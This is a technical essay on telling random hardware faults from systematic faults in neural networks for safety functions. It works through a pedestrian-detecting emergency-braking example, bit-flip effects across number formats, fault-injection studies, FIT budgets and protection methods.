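# Distinguishing random hardware faults from systematic faults in neural networks

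## Random and systematic failures in safety engineering

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as a railway signal, a gas shutdown valve or a car's brake controller. Engineers sort failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation or disturbance of parts, and engineers assign them a rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specifying, designing, making or operating a system, and engineers reduce them by following a disciplined development process. A trained neural network's errors do not fit neatly into either category because they follow from fixed numbers, much like a program's errors, but developers can usually describe them only statistically.

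*Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in safety functions, describes how engineers' attention shifted between the two kinds of failure. They worried mostly about random failures while safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and turned to systematic ones as they moved these functions into software. In *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, Brazendale (1995) outlined for Britain's Health and Safety Executive a draft standard that treated random and systematic faults separately. The draft became IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, from which railways, machinery and other sectors derive their own. ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles.

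### A camera that brakes a car

The running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera behind the windscreen takes pictures, a neural network on a chip marks the pedestrians in each picture, and a controller applies the brakes when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not react.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to bring the formula's outputs closer to the right answers on a collection of examples, here street pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, represents the trained network as a function h_θ, where θ stands for the weights. It covers only learning that ends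 before the system enters service. The camera network is trained this way, so every car of the model carries the same weights. Running the trained network on a new picture is called inference. Test data are marked pictures that the developers keep out of training and use afterwards to estimate how often the network will be wrong. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Delseny and colleagues stress that the network's behaviour is determined by data rather than by written instructions, as in ordinary software.

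Safety engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, such as a memory cell in a chip that is stuck at 1. An error is the wrong internal value that the fault produces, such as a weight that reads 0.9 instead of 0.1. A failure is the loss of the required function, such as when the chip reports no pedestrian and the car does not brake. A fault does not always cause an error, since the stuck cell may be one that should hold a 1 anyway, and many errors never cause failures.

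Some engineers use these terms in a different order. *Failures and Failure Classification*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a failure as an event and a fault as the state the item is in afterwards. An error is a deviation that is still within the performance requirement. For example, if a valve must close within 15 seconds, one that has slowed to 14 seconds shows an error, and one that takes 16 has failed. Under either vocabulary, an item can fail only in relation to a stated function. Machine learning also uses "error" for the gap between a learned function and the ideal one, or for the share of test pictures that a network gets wrong. An "error rate" of 2% in that sense does not measure broken memory cells.

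### The two definitions

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs "at a random time" and results from "degradation mechanisms in the hardware".

Nobody can predict the hour in which a given chip will fail, though the yearly number of failures among a hundred thousand chips may be quite steady. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, gives the automotive definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs unpredictably during the part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. Engineers need that distribution to calculate the probability of failure.

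The second part ties the failure to a physical cause and so excludes software, which does not wear out. Read strictly, it also excludes some random hardware faults. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, pointed out that a few stray photons can flip a bit in memory. This is physically random, but it is not what people usually mean by degradation, since the memory is undamaged afterwards. Reading "degradation" as "degradation or disturbance" fixes the problem. Such disturbances, called soft errors, matter for neural networks because they can flip a bit in a weight.

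IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something comparable. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* gives almost the same definition for cars.

Systematic failures are deterministic, but they are not necessarily predictable. Lundteigen and Rausand explain this with a diagram from another standard, ISO/TR 12489. Somebody makes a mistake, which sits in the system unnoticed and has no effect until a certain condition arises. It then produces a failure every time that condition arises, until somebody corrects it. The condition may arise at random, and Lundteigen and Rausand concede that one can then argue that the systematic failure occurs at random too. Schäbe (2025) goes further in *Systematic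 Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, arguing that such failures do occur stochastically and are deterministic only in the sense that one can point to a well-defined cause. An engineer therefore cannot tell from an irregular pattern of failures over time whether the failures are random or systematic.

The clause about modification is a better guide. If a connection in the camera network's chip has corroded, a new chip of the same type restores the function. But if the network fails to detect people under umbrellas because the training pictures contained almost none, a new chip with the same weights will fail in the same way. The developers have to change the data and train the network again. Morgan also asked how anyone could eliminate a failure through documentation. If a data sheet gives the wrong maximum voltage, customers will keep destroying healthy parts until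 the manufacturer corrects the sheet.

### A rate for one, a process for the other

Engineers usually assume that hardware in the middle of its life has a constant failure rate λ. The probability that a part fails within t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. Engineers usually give the rate in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures in a billion hours. If a part has a rate of 10 FIT, the chance that it fails in a car that runs for 8,000 hours is about 8 in 100,000, or about 80 cars in a fleet of a million.

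The assumption of a constant failure rate holds only for part of a component's life. The rate is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then levels off, then rises with wear, so its plot over time is shaped like a bathtub. Schäbe remarks that most analysts still use a constant rate, either because they lack data or because they did not think of anything better.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions through safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The targets limit the average probability of failure on demand for functions needed only occasionally, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the target ranges for functions needed only occasionally.

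| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly band in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

The hourly scale stops at 10⁻⁹, which HSE guidance treats as the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a system in continuous use. Cars have a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists from A to D, with D the most stringent. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT, for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal.

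Systematic faults are given no such number, so the developer has to follow a prescribed process instead. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, lists the steps for software: specify the safety requirements, plan how to validate them, design and write the program, integrate it with the hardware, write the procedures for operation and modification, and validate the whole. The standard requires more at stricter levels. A developer who has taken all the measures for a given level can claim a systematic capability for the element, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. This grade reflects how the element was developed and does not convert into failures per hour. Part 7 of the standard, a catalogue of techniques, also separates the two kinds of failure. The contents list of BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7:2000* (2000) shows one annex on the *control* of random hardware failures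 and another on the *avoidance* of systematic ones. Engineers expect random hardware failures to happen and build in diagnostics and spares to handle them, whereas they try to keep systematic faults out of the system altogether.

Schäbe, who writes only about hardware, gives two reasons for not estimating a failure rate for systematic faults as well as random ones. Analysts take a failure rate from particular conditions, in a laboratory or an earlier product, and apply it to new ones. Heavier loads in the new setting may change the probability law or, more seriously, some influence may make the law stop applying altogether. For example, railway equipment that cannot withstand the traction voltage fails at once if that voltage reaches it, regardless of the life-test results. On this account, the measures against systematic faults are meant to let engineers neglect those faults in the calculation,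 so the computed rate is valid only if the measures work.

Schäbe acknowledges that nobody has proved the measures sufficient for this. Expert committees compiled them from experience, and no one has quantified how far the remaining systematic faults shift the result. There are signs that the shift is not negligible. Lundteigen and Rausand note that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest. Manufacturers report mainly random failures from the flat part of the bathtub curve, while users also see failures from wear and uncorrected design mistakes. A manufacturer's figure of 10 FIT therefore covers only some of a product's failures and understates its total failure rate.

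### What an identical spare is good for

The difference in treatment matters in practice, most clearly in a system with two channels. In this example, the car has two chips of the same type. Both run the camera network on the same picture, and the controller brakes if either reports a pedestrian. The example excludes faults in the camera and the power supply.

If each of two chips has a probability q = 10⁻⁴ of failing during an hour's drive, and the chips fail independently, the probability that both fail is q², or 10⁻⁸. Adding the second chip is a cheap way to make the hardware ten thousand times less likely to fail.

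Now add the umbrellas. Let s = 10⁻⁶ be the probability that in this hour the car meets a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect because of the gap in its training pictures. Both chips hold the same weights and receive the same picture, so they compute the same wrong answer. To a close approximation the probabilities of failure are:

- one chip: q + s ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴
- two chips: q² + s ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶
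- three chips: q³ + s ≈ 1.00 × 10⁻⁶

The second chip cuts the total by a factor of a hundred and the third by about one per cent. No number of further copies will bring it below s. (The values are invented, but the shape of the result does not depend on them.)

A common-cause failure occurs when separate channels fail together from one shared cause. Overheating or a power cut can cause one even when the chips' design has no mistakes. A design mistake copied across channels is a very reliable cause. Lundteigen and Rausand write that a replicated systematic failure results in a common-cause failure when the channels meet similar triggering conditions. Channels with different designs share fewer mistakes, though they are seldom equally good or completely independent.

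### Is any hardware failure really random?

The same failure can meet both definitions. Suppose a badly controlled step in a chip factory leaves some connections too thin. The chips pass their final test and go into cars, where heating and cooling break a few of the connections over the first months. These failures are random because physical degradation causes them at unpredictable times. They are also systematic because correcting the factory step would eliminate them.

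Practice does not settle the question either. The PDS method of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, one of the classifications that Lundteigen and Rausand present, classifies faults in the manufacturing process as systematic. Schäbe describes a closely related case, an under-dimensioned part that breaks from fatigue, as a design error that has activated an additional random failure mechanism. The usual remedy for early failures is burn-in, in which the manufacturer runs new parts before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory. According to Schäbe, IEC 61508 requires burn-in for SIL 3 and SIL 4, and ISO 26262, the standard for cars, requires it from ASIL C upwards, while the main railway and avionics standards for electronic hardware do not mention it.

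*Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an engineering blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, finds that nearly all failures on the bathtub curve, not just early ones, could be reclassified as systematic because better engineering could have removed their causes. Wear-out means that somebody chose a component unfit for the job, and early failures mean that the factory lacked a suitable screening test. Even in the flat part of the curve, root-cause analysis of a returned chip may show that a wider track or denser metal at one spot would have prevented the failure. The same reasoning applies to sensor noise. If a depth camera's readings scatter by 10 millimetres and cause a missed detection, the designer could have bought one that scatters by 5.

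This argument is good, but it misapplies the definition, which covers failures that can *only* be eliminated by a modification. Nearly every failure meets the much weaker condition that a modification would have helped. When a connection breaks after nine years, a new chip of the same design restores the function, and if the new chip fails, it will do so at an unrelated time. A new chip would not fix the problem with the umbrellas. These two cases remain clear, but cases in between are harder to classify because a replacement helps for a while and the next batch has the same weakness.

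Whether a failure counts as random or systematic can depend on how far back engineers trace its causes. RVS's *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary from a research group in Bielefeld, treats a fault as whatever item in a failure's causal history the engineers regard as anomalous. Because that history is long, they need a "stopping rule" to decide where the inquiry ends. If they stop at "the metal gave way", the failure is random. If they go one step further, to "the track was too narrow", it is systematic. The stopping point differs in other documents. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, counts a tired operator's slip as a random failure because its probability may be predictable. IEC 61508 cannot classify it that way because its random category covers only hardware.

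Analog Devices suspects that the dispute is a bit academic, since the standard has measures for both kinds of failure. The distinction matters little to somebody building a sensor module, who will apply both sets of measures anyway. It matters more in a quantitative calculation, which includes random failures but not systematic ones. Analog Devices also considers a definition close to how engineers behave, in which random failures may be those that could be removed only by an unpalatable change, such as a move to a more expensive manufacturing process. By that definition, the distinction is partly a convention about what is worth modelling. A factory manager who can correct the faulty step has good reason to call the thin connections systematic, but a carmaker who buys the chips, cannot inspect that step and sees a low, steady number of failures does better to assign them a failure rate and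 provide a spare.

The convention has limits. The carmaker's choice works because the thin connections break one at a time, in different cars and at different times, so a failure rate is informative and a spare chip helps. But two copies of the same weights give the same answer to the same picture, so a second copy would not help even if a wrong answer were classified as random.

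## What a hardware fault does to a running network

A spare chip helps when a part breaks or a particle flips a bit inside one chip. These faults fit the classical category of random hardware faults well, because engineers can measure how often they occur. Their effect on the network's answer is harder to predict, because it depends on which bit changes, how the chip stores numbers and what is in the picture the network is processing.

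### One weight of 0.5

Chips often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the fraction, so that the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the highest of those eight bits, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the particle flips the lowest fraction bit instead, the weight changes by 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Most other flips are also fairly harmless. For example, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1.

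Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Most weights are that small, so they are vulnerable to the most damaging flip, which changes that bit from 0 to 1. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits change a network's output more often than flips from 1 to 0.

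To store weights as 8-bit integers, the software maps their range onto the whole numbers from −128 to 127 and keeps a scale factor for converting back. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.5 becomes 64, or 01000000 in binary. Flipping the highest bit turns 64 into −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. This change of 1 is the largest that a single flip can cause at this scale.

| Format | 0.5 after a flip in the highest exponent bit (for the integer, the highest bit) | Change after a flip in the lowest bit |
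|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| 16-bit floating point (float16, 5 exponent bits) | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| 16-bit floating point (bfloat16, 8 exponent bits) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | −0.5 | 0.008 |

Of the four formats, the integer fares worst when the lowest bit flips and by far the best when the highest bit flips. Its scale factor is usually a floating-point number and so remains vulnerable, but a network has far fewer scale factors than weights. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected bit flips into language models and found the ranking that the table suggests, with integers recovering best, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

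### From the memory cell to the brakes

Suppose the damaged weight is in an early layer of the camera network. There, the chip moves a small grid of weights across the picture, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Where the value beneath the damaged weight is 0.8, the weight should add 0.4 to the sum, but it now adds about 1.4 × 10³⁸. Because the chip uses the same grid across the whole picture, the error appears nearly everywhere in the part of the layer's output that the grid produces.

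The error may still disappear. If the weight multiplies a value of zero, the product is zero whatever the weight is. Many networks also pass each sum through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so even a large negative sum becomes zero. Engineers call a fault masked when it leaves the final output unchanged.

If nothing masks the error, the next layer multiplies the enormous number by its own weights and spreads it further. A sum may then exceed 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number the format can hold, and become "infinity". Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number". Software can check for both values with little computation. A large but finite number is more dangerous because the network can still produce a list of pedestrians that looks normal but is wrong, which is called silent data corruption.

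Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, studied networks similar to the one in the car. They ran three object detectors (Yolov3, RetinaNet and Faster-RCNN) on image datasets that included driving scenes, and injected 50,000 random single-bit flips. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of missed or falsely reported objects changed without an infinity or a "not a number" occurring. In the worst cases, one flip made a detector report more than a hundred objects that did not exist, or removed about 90% of the correct detections in an image. They saw no relevant effect from flips in the fraction bits.

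How long a soft error affects the network depends on where it occurs. The chip overwrites its intermediate values for every new picture, so an error in one of them spoils only a single picture. Qutub and colleagues point out that the software that tracks objects from one picture to the next can often compensate for this. The chip seldom overwrites the weights, so an error in a stored weight acts much like a permanent fault until the software reloads the weights, perhaps the next time the driver starts the car.

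A truly permanent fault remains after the reload. It is usually modeled as a stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0 or always reads 1. If the highest exponent bit of a small weight is stuck at 0, it does no harm because that bit is already 0, but if it is stuck at 1, it does severe harm. On a driving sequence of 126 images, Qutub and colleagues found that a single stuck-at-1 fault could cause false detections that lasted from image to image and covered up to about 83% of the picture. Tracking software offers little protection against these because it is designed to treat persistent detections as real objects.

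Faults can also hit the circuits that direct the arithmetic. A wrong address may send a correct result to the wrong place in memory or make the program read memory that does not belong to it. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in the integer instructions that calculate addresses mostly crashed the program, while faults in floating-point instructions more often corrupted the answer silently. In the car, a program crash is usually the better outcome, because the controller can detect a missing answer and warn the driver, whereas a well-formed list with one pedestrian missing gives it no sign of an error.

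### Injecting faults on purpose

Natural soft errors are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them deliberately. In a fault injection experiment, they run the network without a fault and record the output. They then run it again on the same input, flip one bit during the run, and compare the two outputs. They usually choose the place, bit and moment at random. After thousands of repetitions, the share of changed outputs estimates the probability that a fault of this type will change the output.

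The methods differ in how closely they imitate the hardware. The quickest changes a weight or an intermediate value in the software that runs the network, so it misses faults in addresses and control circuits. Chai and colleagues worked one level lower, flipping bits in the registers used by individual instructions on a real graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. Simulating the circuit itself is more accurate still, but very slow. Researchers can also put a chip in a particle beam, which causes realistic faults but gives little control over where they occur.

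*SiFI-AI* (2023), by Hoefer and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines two of these methods. It simulates the circuit for a small part of one layer and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software, according to the chip-industry website SemiWiki. The circuit was Gemmini, an open-source accelerator (a chip specialised in the multiplications that networks need) with a 16 × 16 grid of multiplying units.

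| Experiment | Networks | Fault | Number of injections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | NiN, an image classifier | One flip in a simulated accelerator | 3,000 per hardware component | Top label changed in 1.6% of runs with 32-bit numbers, 0.3% with 16-bit numbers |
| *SiFI-AI* | ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, image classifiers | One flip in a data register or control signal | 1.5 million in all | Wrong top label in 2 to 8% of runs for faults in the first ten layers |
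| Chai and colleagues | Six language models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families | One to eight flips in GPU registers | 4,000 runs per model | Crash or changed text in 21.7% of runs with one flip, 85.6% with eight |
| Huang and colleagues | Three language models on 13 tasks | One flip in a weight or intermediate value | Ten per test question and setting | Average accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points |

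The last two rows seem to disagree about language models because the two studies define failure differently and inject different faults. Chai and colleagues count a run as abnormal if the program crashes or if even one token (a word or piece of a word) differs from the fault-free text. Huang and colleagues check only whether the final answer is right, and a model can often phrase a solution differently and still reach the correct number. Huang and colleagues also inject faults only into weights and intermediate values, which excludes the address errors that cause most crashes.

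Chai and colleagues' two percentages are consistent with flips acting independently. If one flip has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, eight independent flips have a 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, chance, which is almost exactly the measured figure. Faults in these models seem neither to offset each other nor to make each other much worse, at least in small numbers.

The experiments agree most clearly that flips in the highest exponent bit do the most damage. In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, a single flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in that bit silently corrupted about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, while flips in the low-order bits corrupted fewer than 1%. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in float16. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the Phi model's accuracy was 63% after flips in the highest exponent bit and at least 80% after flips in any other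 bit.

Huang and colleagues also compared faults in weights with faults in intermediate values. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults. A flip in an intermediate value while the model was reading the problem reduced this to 40.2%, and a flip in a weight reduced it to 38.2%. A faulty weight does more harm because the model uses it again for every token it writes. But a faulty intermediate value does more harm when the answer is a single letter and the fault occurs just as the model produces that letter, because the wrong value then goes almost directly into the answer.

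Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped many weight bits at once in models that solve mathematics and programming problems. They varied the bit error rate, the share of stored bits that are wrong, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. At high rates the models produced strings of nonsense. At low rates the wrong answers were mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning, which looked like the mistakes language models make on healthy hardware.

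Many of them probably were such mistakes. A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so a bit error rate of 10⁻¹² means an average of 0.1 flips per run, and about nine runs in ten contain no fault. The results are more informative from about 10⁻⁹ upwards, where the same model has more than a hundred wrong bits. Just above that rate, all the corrupted programming answers turned into nonsense. Wen and colleagues give typical bit error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage.

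### Low vulnerability and an 8% error rate

Clause 9.4.4 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) states that deep neural networks have been shown to have low vulnerability to soft errors. *SiFI-AI* found error probabilities of up to 8%. In SemiWiki's review, Raúl Camposano took that result as confirmation that networks are resilient, while Paul Cunningham called the error probability far too high for safe driving.

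Both readings are defensible because the 8% is a conditional probability. It is the chance of a wrong label once a fault has occurred, and doesn't account for how often faults occur. If the registers in question have a combined fault rate of 100 FIT, a 5% chance of a wrong label per fault produces wrong labels at a rate of 5 FIT. With a combined fault rate of 10,000 FIT, the result is 500 FIT. The network is equally resilient in both cases, but only the first could meet the 10 FIT target for ASIL D.

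For "low", the technical report cites, among other sources, the 2017 conference paper that Li and colleagues revisit in their 2025 article. They agree that only a small fraction of injected faults reach the output, and their table of results from several studies lists probabilities between about 0.1% and 1.6%. But they also calculated that the accelerators of the time exceeded the failure rates suggested by safety standards, and they present their work as correcting the belief that networks tolerate soft errors on their own. The technical report's sentence is therefore accurate about single faults but a poor guide to whether a chip needs protection.

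The percentages are also hard to compare. *SiFI-AI* injects faults under conditions that avoid masking, which raises the share of wrong answers above what random flips would give. The image-classifier studies count any change of the top label, whether a truck becomes a van or a bird. The studies also disagree about which layers are most sensitive. *SiFI-AI* found faults in early layers more harmful, Li and colleagues found later layers worse in two of their networks, and Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks of their language models the most sensitive. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) warns that simulated fault studies apply mainly to their own set-ups and sometimes give inconsistent results, so an engineer who needs a number for the camera network has to run the injections on that network.

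### A budget in FIT

Such a number goes into a calculation like the following. All four inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Result so far | What the input depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the weights | 800 megabits | | Size of the network, number format |
| Rate of bit flips | 100 FIT per megabit | 80,000 FIT | Memory technology, voltage, radiation |
| Share of flips that are dangerous | 1% | 800 FIT | Trained weights, test images, definition of "dangerous" |
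| Share that escapes error correction | 0.1% | 0.8 FIT | Correction scheme, how often several bits flip together |

The memory would hold 25 million 32-bit weights. At 80,000 FIT, one car would have a flip about every 12,500 hours of driving. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have 32,000 flips a year, of which 320 would be dangerous. With error correction, the fleet would have one dangerous flip about every three years.

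Unlike the other inputs, the third can't be read off a data sheet. Engineers estimate it by injecting faults into a particular trained network while it processes particular test images. Suppose the developers add pictures of people under umbrellas to the training data and retrain the network. The chip and the amount of memory stay the same, but the new weights may leave more detections close to the threshold, where a smaller disturbance can lose them. If the dangerous share rises from 1% to 3%, the final figure rises from 0.8 to 2.4 FIT. The developers therefore have to repeat the injections after retraining.

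*Safety Grading in DNNs* (Murphy, 2024) describes an experiment showing how much this input can vary. Researchers from Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas injected faults into a simulated 256 × 256 grid of multiplying units that performed the arithmetic for all the layers. Accuracy fell by about 80% on two collections of simple images but by only about 30% on a third collection, CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because a network that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with language models, where faults seemed to do almost no damage on some multilingual questions that the models were already close to guessing on. A low dangerous share can therefore be a sign that the network was inaccurate before the fault.

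The multiplication in the table also favours the manufacturer, because it applies the 1% to the flips that escape error correction as if they were a random sample of all flips. The flips that escape are mainly cases in which several bits of one word flip together. Huang and colleagues found that average accuracy fell to 61.9% with two flips in the same weight and to 64.0% with one. The difference is small but unfavourable to the manufacturer, and the budget needs a separate injection experiment for multiple flips.

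Finally, the budget covers only the stored weights. Suppose the chip also has one megabit of unprotected registers with the same 100 FIT per megabit, and 5% of the flips there are dangerous. These registers contribute 5 FIT, six times as much as the 800 megabits of protected memory. Li and colleagues make the same point about real designs, where the small storage elements in the arithmetic circuits limit the chip's reliability once the memory has error correction. The 10 FIT target applies to the whole chip, so the accelerator can use only part of it.

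### Protecting the chip

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits, which can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. It suits weights well because they stay in memory for a long time. It does not protect against errors that arise during multiplication, and manufacturers often leave it out of some on-chip memories to save cost. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write in *Special Session* that newer manufacturing technologies suffer more from multi-bit flips that today's codes cannot detect and correct.

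Angione and colleagues also describe permanent defects that pass the factory's tests and later corrupt results only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and workload. *ReaLM* (2025), which proposes protection for language models, sets permanent errors aside as relatively easy to detect. That is reasonable for a bit that is always stuck at 1, which a self-test at start-up can find, but much too optimistic for defects that corrupt results only under certain conditions.

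**Duplicated computation** catches errors in the arithmetic as well. Two chips perform the same work in step, and a comparator raises an alarm when their results differ. Murphy's reviewers note that this doubles the cost of an expensive chip and uses more power. A third chip allows a majority vote, so the system can keep running after a fault. It is cheaper to repeat the calculation on the same chip, but both runs may then read the same damaged data. Huang and colleagues tested a limited version in which a language model generates the first token of its answer twice. This detected 82% of the harmful faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the stored context that both attempts used, so both produced the same wrong token.

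**Checksums on matrix products** can detect errors in a layer's main computation, which multiplies a table of inputs A by a table of weights W. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Adding up the columns of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by W gives (62, 72). The columns of the product should have the same sums, and here they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error. With floating-point numbers, the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

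The check takes much less computation than a second multiplication when the tables are large. Huang and colleagues applied it only to the layers where errors did the most harm, which accounted for about 31% of the multiplication work, and recovered 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy. But this version of the check cannot detect a weight that was already wrong in memory, because the faulty W appears on both sides of the comparison. To detect such a weight, developers need to calculate sums over the correct weights in advance and store those sums separately.

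**Clipping** relies on the worst errors being very large. Before deployment, developers record the smallest and largest values that each layer produces on representative pictures. Li and colleagues widened these ranges by 10% and treated any value outside them as a sign of a fault, which caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the output. Their later tool, Ranger, forces values back into the permitted range instead of raising an alarm. A value of 1.4 × 10³⁸ then becomes the largest normal value, an error the rest of the network can often tolerate. Across eight networks, this improved resilience by a factor of 3 to 50 with no loss of accuracy. Clipping misses errors that stay within the normal range, and an unusual picture may legitimately produce a value outside it.

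Replacing floating-point numbers with integers limits errors in a similar way, but it can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues used 8-bit integers in selected layers of one model. On a set of science questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, while accuracy without a fault fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. By these figures, the change raises average accuracy only if more than roughly four runs in ten contain a fault. No working chip produces faults that often, so the change makes sense only for a developer who already wants integers for speed or to save memory.

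**Fault-aware training** simulates hardware errors while the network learns, so that training favours weights that still work when some values are wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists it as an option where developers can predict the errors, and the resulting resilience is specific to the faults they simulated. *ReaLM* rates fault-aware fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained network, as poorly suited to large models. Because the method produces different weights, the new network may miss pedestrians that the old one detected, even on a fault-free chip, so developers have to repeat the ordinary accuracy tests as well as the fault injections.

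## Why a deterministic network seems to fail at random

A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images still misses some of them on a fault-free chip. These misses look much like hardware failures because they are rare and occur at irregular times in different cars. But the weights are the ones the developers installed, and the chip multiplied them correctly. Clause 8.4.1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, notes that AI models are often deterministic although their output seems probabilistic. The clause attributes this appearance to the environment, which has so many possible states and changes so often that developers can hardly ensure a suitable reaction to every state.

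### The argument from determinism

The case for calling such a miss a systematic failure has three premises:

1. A failure is systematic if it follows deterministically from a certain cause and only a modification can eliminate it.
2. With fixed weights and exactly repeated arithmetic, the same picture always gives the same wrong answer.
3. Changing the data, the design or the training changes that answer.

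If all three hold, the miss is systematic. The first is the IEC 61508 definition, and the other two are claims about networks. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues accept the claim about repetition. They write that software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, and that a component built from data does too. They say this is why safety standards set no probability targets for software.

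A deterministic program is certain to give the same output for the same input only if "input" includes everything the program has stored. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times and then fails when the counter wraps round to zero, even if the rest of the input has not changed. The car's software also stores information between runs, since it tracks people from one picture to the next.

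Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, handle this by treating a whole course of events as one input, which they call a demand. In their example, a demand is a sequence of temperature and pressure readings in a nuclear reactor. For the car, it could be one encounter with a pedestrian, from the moment the person comes into view until the danger has passed. (Some chips also add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so the arithmetic does not always repeat exactly.)

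### Looking for the cause

The definition requires "a certain cause". In an ordinary program, an engineer can often point to a faulty line, such as one that tests for "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". When a neural network misses a pedestrian, the error results from millions of multiplications, and an engineer cannot call any single weight wrong because there is no correct value to compare it with. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains in clause 9.2.1 that the training data take the place of individual requirements, so engineers cannot trace a behaviour back to one statement in a specification.

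Engineers can look further back, to how the network was made. Delseny and colleagues divide the gap between a trained network and the ideal function into three errors. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights would make the formula match the ideal function. Estimation error arises because the training pictures are only a sample of what the car will meet. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops at weights that are not the best ones for those pictures. These errors come from design, data and training, which are the kinds of cause the definition covers. However, they describe the network as a whole, so an engineer can seldom attribute a particular missed pedestrian to one of them.

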